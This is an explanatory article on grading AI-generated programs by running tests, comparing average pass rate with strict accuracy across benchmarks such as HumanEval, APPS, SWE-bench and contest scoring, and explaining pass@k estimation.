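# Grading generated programs by running tests: average pass rate, strict accuracy and what functional tests miss

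## How a generated program is graded by running tests

Researchers measure how well an AI model writes code mostly by running the code. A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a procedure for grading the answers. For each task, the model receives a description and returns a program. Separate software, called the harness, runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A test case is one input and the output or behaviour expected for it, and a test suite is all the test cases for one task.

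Researchers want to know whether a generated program is functionally correct, meaning that it does what the task asks on every valid input. A harness cannot try every input, since even a function that takes two lists of integers has infinitely many, so it runs the program on a finite set of tests and records which ones it passes. The benchmark's designers can then give credit for the fraction of tests passed or accept the program only if it passes them all.

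### Why running code replaced comparing text

Earlier work on code generation mostly graded programs by their text. A common metric was BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short sequences of words (in code, tokens) a candidate shares with a human-written reference. BLEU makes some sense for translation, because good translations of a sentence tend to share phrases, but much less for programs. Two correct programs can use different algorithms and variable names and have hardly a line in common, and a broken program can differ from a correct one by a single character, such as `<` in place of `<=`.

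Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They computed BLEU scores between Codex's programs and each problem's reference solution, the program that the benchmark's designers take to be correct. For four randomly chosen problems, they plotted the scores of correct and incorrect programs separately. The two distributions overlapped so much that a high BLEU score was weak evidence that a program worked.

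Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, found that BLEU can rise while correctness falls. They compared each generated program with every human solution to the same problem and kept the best BLEU score. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, the strongest model they tested, average BLEU rose from 27.1 on introductory problems to 29.1 on interview problems and 29.3 on competition problems. Its programs passed every test on 3.9% of introductory problems (about 39 of 1,000), 0.57% of interview problems (about 17 of 3,000) and none of the 1,000 competition problems. BLEU also ranked the models in the wrong order. The much smaller GPT-2 0.1B outscored GPT-Neo on both harder levels, although it solved fewer interview problems and, like GPT-Neo, no competition problems.

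These models are very weak by present standards, but the objection to BLEU also applies to stronger models, which have even more ways to write a correct program that looks nothing like the reference. Running the code avoids this problem, and programmers already check their work this way. Chen and colleagues point to test-driven development, in which a team writes the tests before the program and counts the work as done when the tests pass.

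### Four benchmark designs

Most later benchmarks are based on one of four designs. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, consists of short Python functions. The model receives the first line of the function and a docstring, a plain-English description inside the code, and writes the rest. The team wrote all the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published problems. APPS instead collected its problems from coding websites such as Codeforces and Kattis, and its problem statements average 293 words.

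Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, built CodeContests to train and test AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. They split the problems by date, so all the training data was public before the test problems appeared. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, took their tasks from GitHub issues, which are bug reports or feature requests for real software. The model has to edit the software's codebase, and these codebases average 438,000 lines.

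| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model produces | Tests per problem (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (2021) | 164 hand-written functions | the body of a Python function | 7.7 |
| APPS (2021) | 10,000 problems, half for training and half for testing | a Python function or a whole program | 21.2 in the test set |
| CodeContests (2022) | 13,328 training, 117 validation and 165 test problems | a whole program | in the test set, 1.7 examples, 9.4 hidden and 192.7 generated |
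| SWE-bench (2023) | 2,294 issues from 12 Python repositories | a patch to existing code | 120.8, of which 9.1 must start passing |

Scores on these benchmarks have risen sharply, while the basic grading procedure has changed less. In 2021, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem. Claude 2, the best model in the original SWE-bench experiments, resolved 1.96% of the issues. By February 2026, the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by human engineers, was 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting the benchmark that month because of faulty tests and because some of the tasks had appeared in models' training data.

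### The grading run, step by step

In a HumanEval run, the model receives the task text and continues it. Codex would otherwise go on to write more functions, so Chen and colleagues cut off its output as soon as it began a new function, class or print statement. Chat models surround their code with explanation, so Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, extracted the code blocks from ChatGPT's replies. They also raised the length limit for some tasks, because ChatGPT repeated so much of the problem description that about 11% of its solutions would not fit. A program that breaks off halfway fails its tests whatever the model's ability, so the way the output is extracted and cut off can affect the score.

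The harness next joins the task text, the model's code and a test function into one program, and adds a last line that calls the test function on the model's function. In one of the two APPS formats, the harness calls a function and checks the value it returns. In the other, the program reads its input as text and prints an answer, as in a programming contest.

The harness uses hidden tests, which the model does not see while it writes the program. If the model could see every test, a program that only stored the listed answers would pass. A contest statement usually includes one or two worked examples, and AlphaCode used these to filter its own candidates before submitting any. The hidden tests, which tend to be longer and more demanding, then determined whether a submission passed. These tests are hidden only in the sense that they are not in the prompt, and the model may still have seen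 the task in its training data. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

The program then runs without anyone having read it. It may delete files or try to open network connections, by accident or because the model learned from malicious code on GitHub. Chen and colleagues therefore ran every program in a sandbox, an isolated environment built on gVisor. gVisor emulates the host machine's resources so that the program never touches the real ones, and firewall rules blocked all network traffic except what the experiment needed. In the public version of the harness, OpenAI's *human-eval*, the line that executes the code is commented out so that users read a safety warning before enabling it.

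A program can also loop forever, so the harness needs a time limit. The original HumanEval limit was three seconds for the whole suite. Liu and colleagues, who added many more tests, replaced it with a limit for each test of four times the reference solution's running time or 200 milliseconds, whichever is longer. Contest problems have their own limits, and the example problem Li and colleagues use allows 2 seconds and 256 megabytes of memory.

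Time limits are on a different scale for agents, which work through a task in many steps and run commands as they go. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks in a command-line environment, set a flat limit of eight hours per task in version 4.0, which frontier models rarely reach. Its maintainers had reason to be generous, because Anthropic reported in February 2026 that success on an earlier version rose by 6 percentage points when its engineers removed the caps on computing resources. Two published scores may therefore differ only because the models ran under different limits.

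### Comparing outputs

By default, the harness counts a program's answer as correct only if it exactly matches the expected output. This is too strict for decimal numbers, because computers round them and two correct calculations can differ in the last digits. Liu and colleagues accept a difference of up to 10⁻⁶ unless the HumanEval problem states its own tolerance. Li and colleagues allow 10⁻⁵ and also ignore differences in spacing and capitalization. Some contest problems have stricter format rules, so in principle this leniency could let a wrong answer pass, but Li and colleagues found no such case when they checked accepted programs by hand.

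Many problems have more than one right answer. A task may ask for any route through a maze, or any sequence that satisfies some condition, and comparing outputs with a single stored answer would then fail correct programs. These problems need a checker, a small program that reads the input and the candidate's output and decides whether the output is valid. Contest organisers also call it a special judge. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a study of automated code judging, includes a checker for a contest problem that asks for an optimal value and an assignment of positions that achieves it. The checker verifies the value, then rebuilds the solution from the submitted positions to see whether it has the required form.

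Writing a checker for every such problem takes effort, and benchmark designers have sometimes skipped it. Li and colleagues estimated from human submissions that about a quarter of the CodeContests validation problems have several correct outputs. They still accepted only the output that most human solutions gave, and acknowledged that this could understate what the model could do. Accepting any output that some human solution had produced would have rejected fewer correct programs, but it let through significantly more incorrect ones. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) excluded every problem that needs a special judge, which avoids these grading errors but leaves out a class of tasks.

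*CodeContests+* (2025), a rebuilt version of the CodeContests dataset, uses a language model to choose or write a checker for each problem. The model reads the problem statement and decides whether more than one answer is possible. If only one is, it picks a ready-made checker, such as one for integers, decimal numbers or yes/no answers. If several are, it writes a new checker, which must accept the sample output in the problem statement. If the checker rejects that output, the model receives the error and tries again. This is a weak test, since a checker that accepted every output would also pass.

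The contest-style grading in *Beyond the Verdict* uses a validator, a reference solution and a checker. The validator first confirms that a new test input obeys the problem's rules. The system then runs the reference solution and the candidate program on that input and passes the two outputs to the checker. The candidate fails if it crashes or if the checker rejects its output. The public data for 39 of the contest problems had no validators, so the researchers wrote them.

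### What the harness records

The HumanEval harness records each program as passed, timed out, or failed with an error message. Crashes and wrong answers are both recorded as failures. The test function stops at the first failed check, so the original harness does not distinguish a program that fails one test from a program that fails all of them. Measuring the fraction of tests passed requires running the tests separately, as the APPS harness does. In their own APPS results, Chen and colleagues also counted separately the programs whose only fault was slowness.

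The number of tests depends partly on how the cases are grouped into files. Contest input files often contain many small cases, and the program has to answer all of them in one run. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, 439 of the 500 problems had this form. A file with ten cases counts as one test, so one wrong answer fails the whole test. If each case had its own file, the same program would pass nine of ten tests.

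### Grading a change to a repository

In SWE-bench, the reference solution is the fix that human developers merged, and the tests are those they added or changed along with it. Jimenez and colleagues ran these tests on each candidate task before and after the human fix. Tests that went from failing to passing, called fail-to-pass tests, check whether a generated change solves the issue. Tests that passed both times, called pass-to-pass tests, check whether the change broke something that used to work. They dropped tasks with no fail-to-pass test. This and other filters cut about 90,000 proposed code changes down to 2,294 tasks.

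To grade a model's patch, the harness resets the repository to its state before the human fix, installs the software in a matching environment, adds the test files and applies the patch. If the patch doesn't apply, the harness tries a mechanical repair of its formatting. If that fails, the score is zero and no tests run. This was common in 2023, when only 43% of Claude 2's patches applied. Otherwise the harness runs the tests, reads the status of each from the log, and compares the statuses with the two stored lists. A test missing from the log counts as a failure.

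The patch succeeds only if every test on both lists passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the same rule in the benchmark's official grading service, which now runs each attempt in a standard container so that repeated runs give the same result. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, an edit that passes the fail-to-pass tests solves the issue. This is true only for the behavior those tests check, and only 40% of tasks in the full benchmark have more than one fail-to-pass test.

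### A worked example: HumanEval problem 58

Problem 58 in HumanEval asks for a function that takes two lists and returns their common elements, sorted and without duplicates. Liu and colleagues show a ChatGPT solution that finds the common elements and sorts them correctly. Its return statement then converts the sorted list to a set and back to a list, presumably to remove duplicates. A Python set does not keep its elements in sorted order, so this conversion can undo the sorting.

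The paper shows three inputs from the original benchmark and one from EvalPlus, the authors' system for generating extra tests.

| Input lists | Expected output | Program's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4,3,2,8] and [] | [] | [] | pass |
| [5,3,2,8] and [3,2] | [2,3] | [2,3] | pass |
| [4,3,2,8] and [3,2,4] | [2,3,4] | [2,3,4] | pass |
| [6,8,1] and [6,8,1] | [1,6,8] | [8,1,6] | fail |

The faulty program passes the three original tests by luck. The standard Python interpreter keeps a small set in eight slots, and the slot for a small positive integer is its remainder after division by eight. When the program turns the set back into a list, it reads the slots in order, so 2, 3 and 4 come out sorted. But 8 has remainder 0, so it comes out ahead of 1 and 6. None of the three original inputs has a common element above 7, so on those inputs the program gives the same output as a correct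 one.

The program passes the tests for all three original inputs but fails on the fourth. Adding the fourth test therefore lowers the fraction of tests passed from 1.00 to 0.75 and changes the all-or-nothing grade from solved to unsolved.

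## Average pass rate and all-or-nothing acceptance

After the harness runs the tests, researchers combine thousands of results into a score for the model. Hendrycks and colleagues used two scores for APPS. Test case average is the average fraction of tests that each program passes, and strict accuracy is the fraction of programs that pass every test. Most later benchmarks report one or both, often under other names.

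### The two formulas

The test case average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} r_{ij}$$

and strict accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i} r_{ij}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of problems and $m_i$ is the number of test cases for problem $i$. $r_{ij}$ is 1 if the model's program for problem $i$ gives the expected output on test case $j$, and 0 otherwise.

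The formulas differ only in how they combine the results for one problem. The test case average takes the mean of the ones and zeros. Strict accuracy multiplies them, so a single 0 makes the product 0. Both formulas then average over the problems. On the four tests shown for HumanEval problem 58, the faulty program's results are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which have a mean of 0.75 and a product of 0.

*Less is More* (Kuznia, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) lists the four results that the APPS grading code can return for a test: a syntax error, a crash, a wrong answer or a pass. Only passes count towards either score.

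### How the scores respond to changes in the tests

Strict accuracy can never exceed the test case average on the same results. A program that passes every test for a problem scores 1 under both formulas. A program that fails at least one test scores 0 under strict accuracy but may score above 0 under the average. The two overall scores are equal only when every program passes all of its tests or none of them.

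Adding a test to a suite can lower strict accuracy or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it, because a program that already failed a test still fails the suite. The average pass rate can rise or fall. A program that passes one of three tests scores 33%. If the program passes a fourth test, its score rises to 50%, and if it fails, its score falls to 25%. Adding many easy tests can therefore raise the average even though no program has improved.

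The average also depends on how it weights the problems. The APPS formula first computes a fraction for each problem, so a problem with two tests counts as much as one with 200. Pooling all the tests would give more weight to problems with large suites. The two methods can give widely different results when suite sizes vary. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asks models to rebuild existing programs from their documentation and a compiled copy, and checks each task with between 224 and 14,645 tests. If a model passed every test on either the smallest or the largest task and none on the other, its average over the two would be 50%, but its pooled pass rate would be 1.5% if it had passed the smallest and 98.5% if it had passed the largest.

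### What the gap between the scores means

The gap between the two scores comes entirely from programs that fail at least one test. If $A$ is the test case average and $S$ is strict accuracy, both written as fractions, then

$$\frac{A-S}{1-S}$$

is the average share of tests that the failing programs passed. A small value means that most failing programs failed nearly everything, and a large value means that many of them passed most of their tests.

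Neither score can be calculated from the other, because strict accuracy depends on how the failed tests are distributed among programs. Suppose each problem has 21 tests, about the average in the APPS test set, and a model's programs pass each test with probability 0.95, so the expected test case average is 95%. If the tests are independent, a program passes all 21 with probability 0.95²¹, and strict accuracy is about 34%. If each program either passes all its tests or fails them all, strict accuracy is 95%. If most programs fail exactly one test and the rest fail two, strict accuracy is zero.

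Real test results are rarely independent, since all the tests for a problem run the same code. A program based on a misreading of the task will probably fail most of its tests, while one that mishandles empty lists fails only the tests that contain an empty list. The second kind of fault lowers the average pass rate only slightly, but the program gets no credit under strict accuracy.

Strict accuracy also depends on the number of tests. If a program had an independent 99% chance of passing each test, it would pass a suite of 21 tests about 81% of the time, but a suite of 770, the median in ProgramBench, only about 0.04% of the time. Assuming independence exaggerates the effect, but strict scoring is still much harsher on a benchmark with hundreds of tests per task than on one with eight.

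### Credit for a constant answer

Some contest problems have only two possible answers, YES and NO. If NO is correct for half of a problem's tests, a one-line program that always prints NO passes those tests without reading its input. It adds 0.5 to the total used for the average pass rate and nothing to strict accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that even the models of 2021 easily limited their output to the two permitted words. If a problem has only two or three tests, such a guess can pass them all.

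This problem is more extreme in repository benchmarks. In an average SWE-bench task, fewer than a tenth of the tests fail before the human fix, so a model that changed nothing would pass about 92%. Researchers who want a partial score for this kind of task have to remove the credit a model would get for changing nothing.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) counts only the tests that the change should repair, using the share of fail-to-pass tests that pass after the patch. A patch that repairs seven of ten such tests scores 0.70, although the task remains unresolved. The score does not reflect any damage to features that used to work. *SkillGLoW* (2026), a study of agents that build up reusable skills, instead multiplies the pass rates on the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. An empty patch passes all the pass-to-pass tests but none of the fail-to-pass tests, so it scores zero.

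*Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) measures the free credit directly by running each project's own tests on the original code and on a version with the code removed, which still passes some of them. It then rescales the score so that the empty version earns 0 and the original earns 1. If the original passes 95 tests, the empty version 20 and the model's version 65, the score is (65 − 20)/(95 − 20), or 0.60. Yang and colleagues discard any test that a dummy program passes. Both corrections remove only the credit that the baseline program also earns. An empty program prints nothing, so subtracting its score would not remove the credit a program gets for always printing NO.

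Using a harmonic mean instead of an ordinary one can also help. In *CodeSpecBench* (2026), models write a specification that should accept valid behaviour and reject invalid behaviour. The fraction-based score uses the harmonic mean of the success rates on valid and invalid cases, which is twice their product divided by their sum. A specification that accepts everything is right on all the valid cases and wrong on all the invalid ones, so it scores zero, whereas an ordinary mean would give it 50%.

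### The APPS results of 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues reported both scores for four models. GPT-Neo and the two GPT-2 models were trained on APPS problems, while the much larger GPT-3 was given only two examples in its prompt. Each cell below gives the test case average, then strict accuracy, in percent.

| Model | Introductory (1,000 problems) | Interview (3,000) | Competition (1,000) | All (5,000) |
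|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 5.64 / 1.00 | 6.93 / 0.33 | 4.37 / 0.00 | 6.16 / 0.40 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 7.40 / 1.30 | 9.11 / 0.70 | 5.05 / 0.00 | 7.96 / 0.68 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 14.68 / 3.90 | 9.85 / 0.57 | 6.54 / 0.00 | 10.15 / 1.12 |
| GPT-3 175B | 0.57 / 0.20 | 0.65 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.06 |

GPT-Neo's average pass rate on introductory problems, 14.68%, was almost four times its strict accuracy. The formula for the gap shows that its failing programs passed about 11% of their tests, so most of them were far from a solution. The tests it passed also tended to belong to the same problems. It solved 39 problems in 1,000, whereas it would have been expected to solve at most about 22 if it had passed each test independently with a probability of 14.68%, since every problem has at least two tests.

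On interview problems, the two scores rank the best two models differently. GPT-Neo has a higher average pass rate than GPT-2 1.5B (9.85% versus 9.11%) but lower strict accuracy (0.57% versus 0.70%). The difference in strict accuracy is about four problems in 3,000, which is too few to show that GPT-2 was the better model.

The two scores also rank problem difficulty differently. Both GPT-2 models have a higher average pass rate on interview problems than on introductory ones, but lower strict accuracy. The strict accuracy ranking matches the difficulty labels. The averages may be higher on interview problems because those suites contained more tests that a wrong program could pass, but the table alone can't confirm this.

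On competition problems, every strict score is zero, and only the average separates the models. Among the three models trained on APPS, the average rises with model size. GPT-Neo's programs matched more outputs than GPT-2's did, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that GPT-Neo was closer to solving the problems. A model that solved nothing could reach GPT-Neo's 6.54% by always printing NO, if 13% of the problems had YES or NO answers in equal numbers.

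### Arguments for and against partial credit

Hendrycks and colleagues reported the average because programs often handle ordinary inputs but miss corner cases, and strict accuracy could hide improvements while models were so weak. They wrote that finished programs should pass every test, and that future research might use strict accuracy alone once models were capable enough.

Later the same year, Chen and colleagues used only strict accuracy for Codex, noting that the average pass rate gives credit to incorrect solutions. They thought the APPS paper had reported the average only to reduce variance, because the strict scores were so low.

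The argument about variance holds relative to the size of the score. By that measure the average is much steadier than strict accuracy, although it may be noisier in absolute terms. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, uses the standard formula for the uncertainty of an all-or-nothing score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the success rate and $n$ is the number of attempts. For GPT-Neo's strict accuracy of 0.57% on 3,000 interview problems, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, about a quarter of the score. The same formula gives an upper limit for the average's standard error, because partial marks vary less than all-or-nothing marks with the same mean. For GPT-Neo's average of 9.85%, that limit is 0.54 points, about a twentieth of the score.

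Researchers can reduce the noise without giving partial credit by generating more programs per problem. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs for each APPS problem and calculated the share that passed every test. On competition problems, the share was 0.02%, or about one program in 5,000. With one program per problem, the lowest nonzero strict score on 1,000 problems is 0.1%. Generating more programs takes more computation, which is a serious objection when each attempt takes an agent several hours.

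A deeper objection to the average is that the share of tests passed doesn't measure how much work a program still needs. Hendrycks and colleagues show a GPT-2 program for a counting problem that looks plausible but passes no tests. A program with the right algorithm and a one-character mistake in its last line can also fail every test, while the program that always prints NO passes half of its tests even though none of its code is worth keeping. Yang and colleagues note that a single failed test in a large program can imply a fundamental flaw. They say the share of tests passed doesn't reliably track how much of the program works, and recommend it only for comparing models.

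*IDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work inside a code editor, uses near misses to argue for partial credit. On a document translation task, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 92.3% of the tests but did not fully solve the task in five attempts. The paper attributes such failures mostly to output formats and unclear edge cases, and argues that a developer would not regard these programs as complete failures. It adds that passing the last few tests can take a disproportionate amount of engineering effort. Of two programs with the same pass rate, one may need a small fix and the other much more work, and someone has to look at the failed tests to tell which is which.

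### Scoring in programming contests

Programming contests for people use both kinds of scoring. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), which specifies how to package a contest problem for automatic judging, defines "pass-fail" and "scoring" problems. In a pass-fail problem, the default type, a submission is either accepted or rejected. In a scoring problem, an accepted submission also receives a score, which contestants try to maximize.

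The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) uses all-or-nothing judging. At the 2025 World Finals, teams of three had five hours for 12 problems and received credit for a problem only when a submission passed every hidden test. The organisers ranked teams by the number of problems solved and broke ties by time. Each rejected submission added 20 minutes to a team's time if the team later solved that problem.

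The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, has a compromise. The organisers divide each problem into subtasks with different limits on the input, and each subtask is worth some of the problem's 100 points. A slow but correct algorithm may earn the points for small inputs and miss those for large ones. According to the IOI's *Contest Rules* (2025), the score for a subtask is normally the lowest score on any of its test cases, so one failed test forfeits the subtask. For a single submission, the problem score is

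$$\sum_{g}\min_{t\in g}s_t,$$

where $g$ is a subtask, $t$ is one of its tests and $s_t$ is the number of points the program earns on that test. If all the tests belong to one subtask, this is all-or-nothing judging. If each test is its own subtask and all are worth the same, the score is proportional to the fraction of tests passed.

Subtasks keep some of the advantages of strict accuracy. Adding a test to a subtask can't raise a program's score on it, and a program that always prints NO earns nothing from a subtask with at least one test whose correct answer is YES. The organisers still have to decide which parts of a problem deserve credit on their own and how much each is worth, and a list of tests doesn't contain that information.

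A contestant's final IOI score adds up their best result on each subtask across all submissions. In the rules' example, one program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, and a second earns 0 and 40. The contestant receives 70 points, although neither program earned more than 40. The total therefore measures what the contestant achieved over several attempts, and may be higher than any single program's score.

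AI researchers now use both contests as benchmarks. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) reports scores for ten models on the 2025 problems. With one program per problem, the open models Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gpt-oss-120b earned almost the same share of IOI points, 40.8% and 40.7%. On the ICPC problems, Qwen solved 32.0% and gpt-oss 45.8%. The scoring may partly explain why the models are further apart on the ICPC, but the contests also set different problems, and this comparison can't separate the two causes.

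The same researchers built a system that revises its programs after seeing the judge's feedback. On IOI 2025, its score with their largest model rose from 343.9 to 502.0 out of 600 over five rounds. On ICPC 2025, it rose from 9.0 to 9.6 problems out of 12 after two rounds, then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the ICPC's accept-or-reject verdicts carry less information than subtask scores. The system also had less room to improve on the ICPC problems because it had solved three quarters of them in the first round. A version built for IOI 2026 scored 535.4 out of 600 in an unofficial run under the contestants' time and submission limits, ahead of the best human score of 498.27.

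Published IOI scores can come from different tasks. For IOI 2025, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) turned each subtask into a separate problem and removed all information about the others, so the model knew which limits its program had to meet. Ficek and colleagues gave the model the whole problem and let it choose which subtasks to attempt.

### Partial credit in benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

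The prediction that strict accuracy would eventually be enough on APPS soon came true. Kuznia and colleagues used strict accuracy alone in 2022. With the original problem statements, a version of Codex passed every test on 42.96% of their introductory problems, 37.70% of their interview problems and 4.76% of their competition problems. Their sample had 373 problems, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 2021 table, but they were high enough to measure progress.

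Since then, benchmark designers have moved to tasks that take hours or days, and strict scores have often fallen back towards zero. Designers have also brought back partial credit, usually as a second score beside an all-or-nothing one. When ProgramBench appeared in May 2026, none of the nine models tested had fully solved any of its 200 tasks. Yang and colleagues kept the share of fully solved tasks as their main score and added the share of tasks on which a model passed at least 95% of the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 led on this second score with 3.0%, followed by Opus 4.6 with 2.5% and Sonnet 4.6 with 1.6%, and the other six models had zero. A program for a task with 770 tests could fail 38 of them and still count towards the second score. In an interview that Snorkel AI published about a week after the launch, the interviewer said that a GPT model had just scored above 0% on the main score.

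On *SWE-EVO* (2025), a benchmark of larger changes to existing software, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b each resolved 2.08% of the tasks. On Fix Rate, the benchmark's measure of partial progress, GPT-4.1 scored 4.65% and gpt-oss-120b scored 2.08%. The paper concludes that GPT-4.1 consistently repairs more tests per task. But the benchmark has only 48 tasks, so 2.08% is a single task. GPT-4.1's extra partial credit is equivalent to about 1.2 resolved tasks and could have come from as few as two. The Fix Rate scores show that GPT-4.1 made some progress that the strict score missed, but not that it did so consistently.

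In *ReCUBE*, Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026) use the two APPS scores under the names strict pass rate and average pass rate. They have models reconstruct a missing Python file from the rest of a repository. They justify partial credit by the design of their tests, each of which exercises a different use of the file. A file that supports seven of ten uses may have some value for the code that depends on those seven. This is a better reason for partial credit than low scores, because it will still apply when models improve.

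The table shows results for models that received the whole repository in the prompt. The last column, calculated with the gap formula, gives the average share of tests passed by files that failed at least one.

| Model | Strict pass rate | Average pass rate | Tests passed by failing files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.57% | 60.43% | 37% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 33.43% | 54.02% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.56% | 51.53% | 31% |
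| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.69% | 40.28% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 25.34% | 38.54% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 25.07% | 36.83% | 16% |
| Devstral Small | 21.76% | 30.20% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18.66% | 23.17% | 6% |

Both scores rank the eight models in the same order, but the average pass rate also reflects how many tests the failed files passed. GPT-5's failed files passed more than a third of the tests on average, while those from Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model, passed almost none.

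The choice of score mattered more when Hong and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini tools for exploring the repository. Its strict pass rate rose to 38.78%, just above GPT-5's, but its average pass rate of 58.39% remained below GPT-5's 60.43%, so which model ranks first depends on the score. The strict pass rates differ by only about four files, so the results show at most that the tools made the smaller model roughly as good as the larger one.

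Other recent work reports the same pair of scores. *SpecCoder* (2026), a method for training models to write code, uses the names Pass@1 and AvgPassRatio. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same names and calls the two scores complementary and widely adopted. *LoopsBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on tasks whose requirements arrive over time, reports a resolve rate and a test pass rate, and includes the second to record partial progress.

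For very long tasks, some designers give credit for stages of the work, as the IOI does. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) grades subtasks separately, which shows an agent's progress even if it never reaches the final goal. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, give agents a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase, such as moving a Lua interpreter through successive versions of the language. An agent passes a step only if its code passes every check for that step, and solves the task only if it passes every step. The verifier grades each step even after an earlier failure, so the researchers can see how many steps an agent completed.

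The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks, and 38 of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. Tasks average 8.3 steps, so if the steps were independent, an agent would need to pass each one about 82% of the time to solve 18.5% of the tasks. An agent can therefore score low on whole tasks and still have a high success rate on single steps. The steps are not independent, though, because each starts from the code the agent wrote in the previous ones, and an early mistake can spoil several later steps.

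SWE-Marathon uses only an all-or-nothing score, although each of its 20 tasks would take a human expert between 40 and 400 hours. For some tasks, an AI agent also checks the finished product by operating it, and the final grade is the lower of the two results, so a broken user interface fails the task even if every other test passes. With five attempts per task, each model has 100 results, and a success rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points by the benchmark's formula. The uncertainty about performance on new tasks is larger, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

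SkillGLoW reports all-or-nothing scores as its headline results but uses partial scores to decide whether to keep a change to an agent's skills. According to the paper, the all-or-nothing score was too sparse for these decisions because the result of a single task could reverse them.

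## Scoring several attempts at the same problem

A language model picks each token partly at random, so it may write a correct program on one attempt and a faulty one on the next. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. Pass@1 is the model's average strict accuracy over many runs.

Chen and colleagues adapted the metric from *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which describes a system that translates pseudocode into C++. *SPoC* measures "success rate at B", where B is a budget of trials. In each trial, the system could compile one candidate program and run it on public tests. After its trials, it had to submit a single program, which also had to pass hidden tests. With 100 trials it succeeded 44.7% of the time, compared with about 25% for its most probable translation. Chen and colleagues used a more generous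 rule that dropped the final choice and counted a problem as solved if any of the k programs passed.

### Estimating pass@k

The obvious method is to generate k programs for each problem and count the problems with at least one correct program. The result is noisy because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 programs per problem and calculated how often k of them, chosen at random, would include a correct one.

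Suppose c of n programs are correct. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to select k programs, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of these selections contain no correct program. The estimate for the problem is therefore

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and the benchmark score is its average over all problems. If 3 of 10 programs are correct and k is 5, there are 252 possible selections, and 21 of them use only the seven incorrect programs. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

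A simpler formula uses the probability that k independent attempts all fail, $(1-p)^k$, where p is the chance of success on one attempt. With the observed rate of 0.3 as p, the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, or 0.832. This is the same as drawing five programs from the ten with replacement, so one failed program can count as several failures even though it was only one attempt.

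A smaller case shows the bias. If p is 0.5, the true pass@2 is 0.75. Two attempts produce zero, one or two correct programs with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The estimator of Chen and colleagues gives 0, 1 and 1 in these cases, which averages to 0.75. The simple formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1, which averages to 0.625. The simple formula can be closer on a single occasion, and in the ten-program example it would be exactly right if p were 0.3. But over many repetitions of that experiment, the number of correct programs would vary, and the simple formula would average only 0.760. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k, so a model can look better just because researchers generated more samples.

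Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem and then averaged. If a model always solves one problem and never solves another, its pass@5 is 50%. Applying the simple formula to the overall success rate of 50% would give 97%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) demonstrates another mistake, entering the number of tests as n and the number of tests passed as c. A single program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a "pass@5" of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.0, although both programs failed.

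On HumanEval, Codex scored 28.8% for pass@1, 46.8% for pass@10 and 72.3% for pass@100. If it had had a 28.8% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, it would have solved about 97% of them within ten attempts. The actual pass@10 was much lower because Codex's chance of success varied so much between problems. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which its success rates were 90%, 17% and 0.5%. Codex would solve the second within ten attempts about 84% of the time, but would solve the third within 100 attempts only about 39% of the time.

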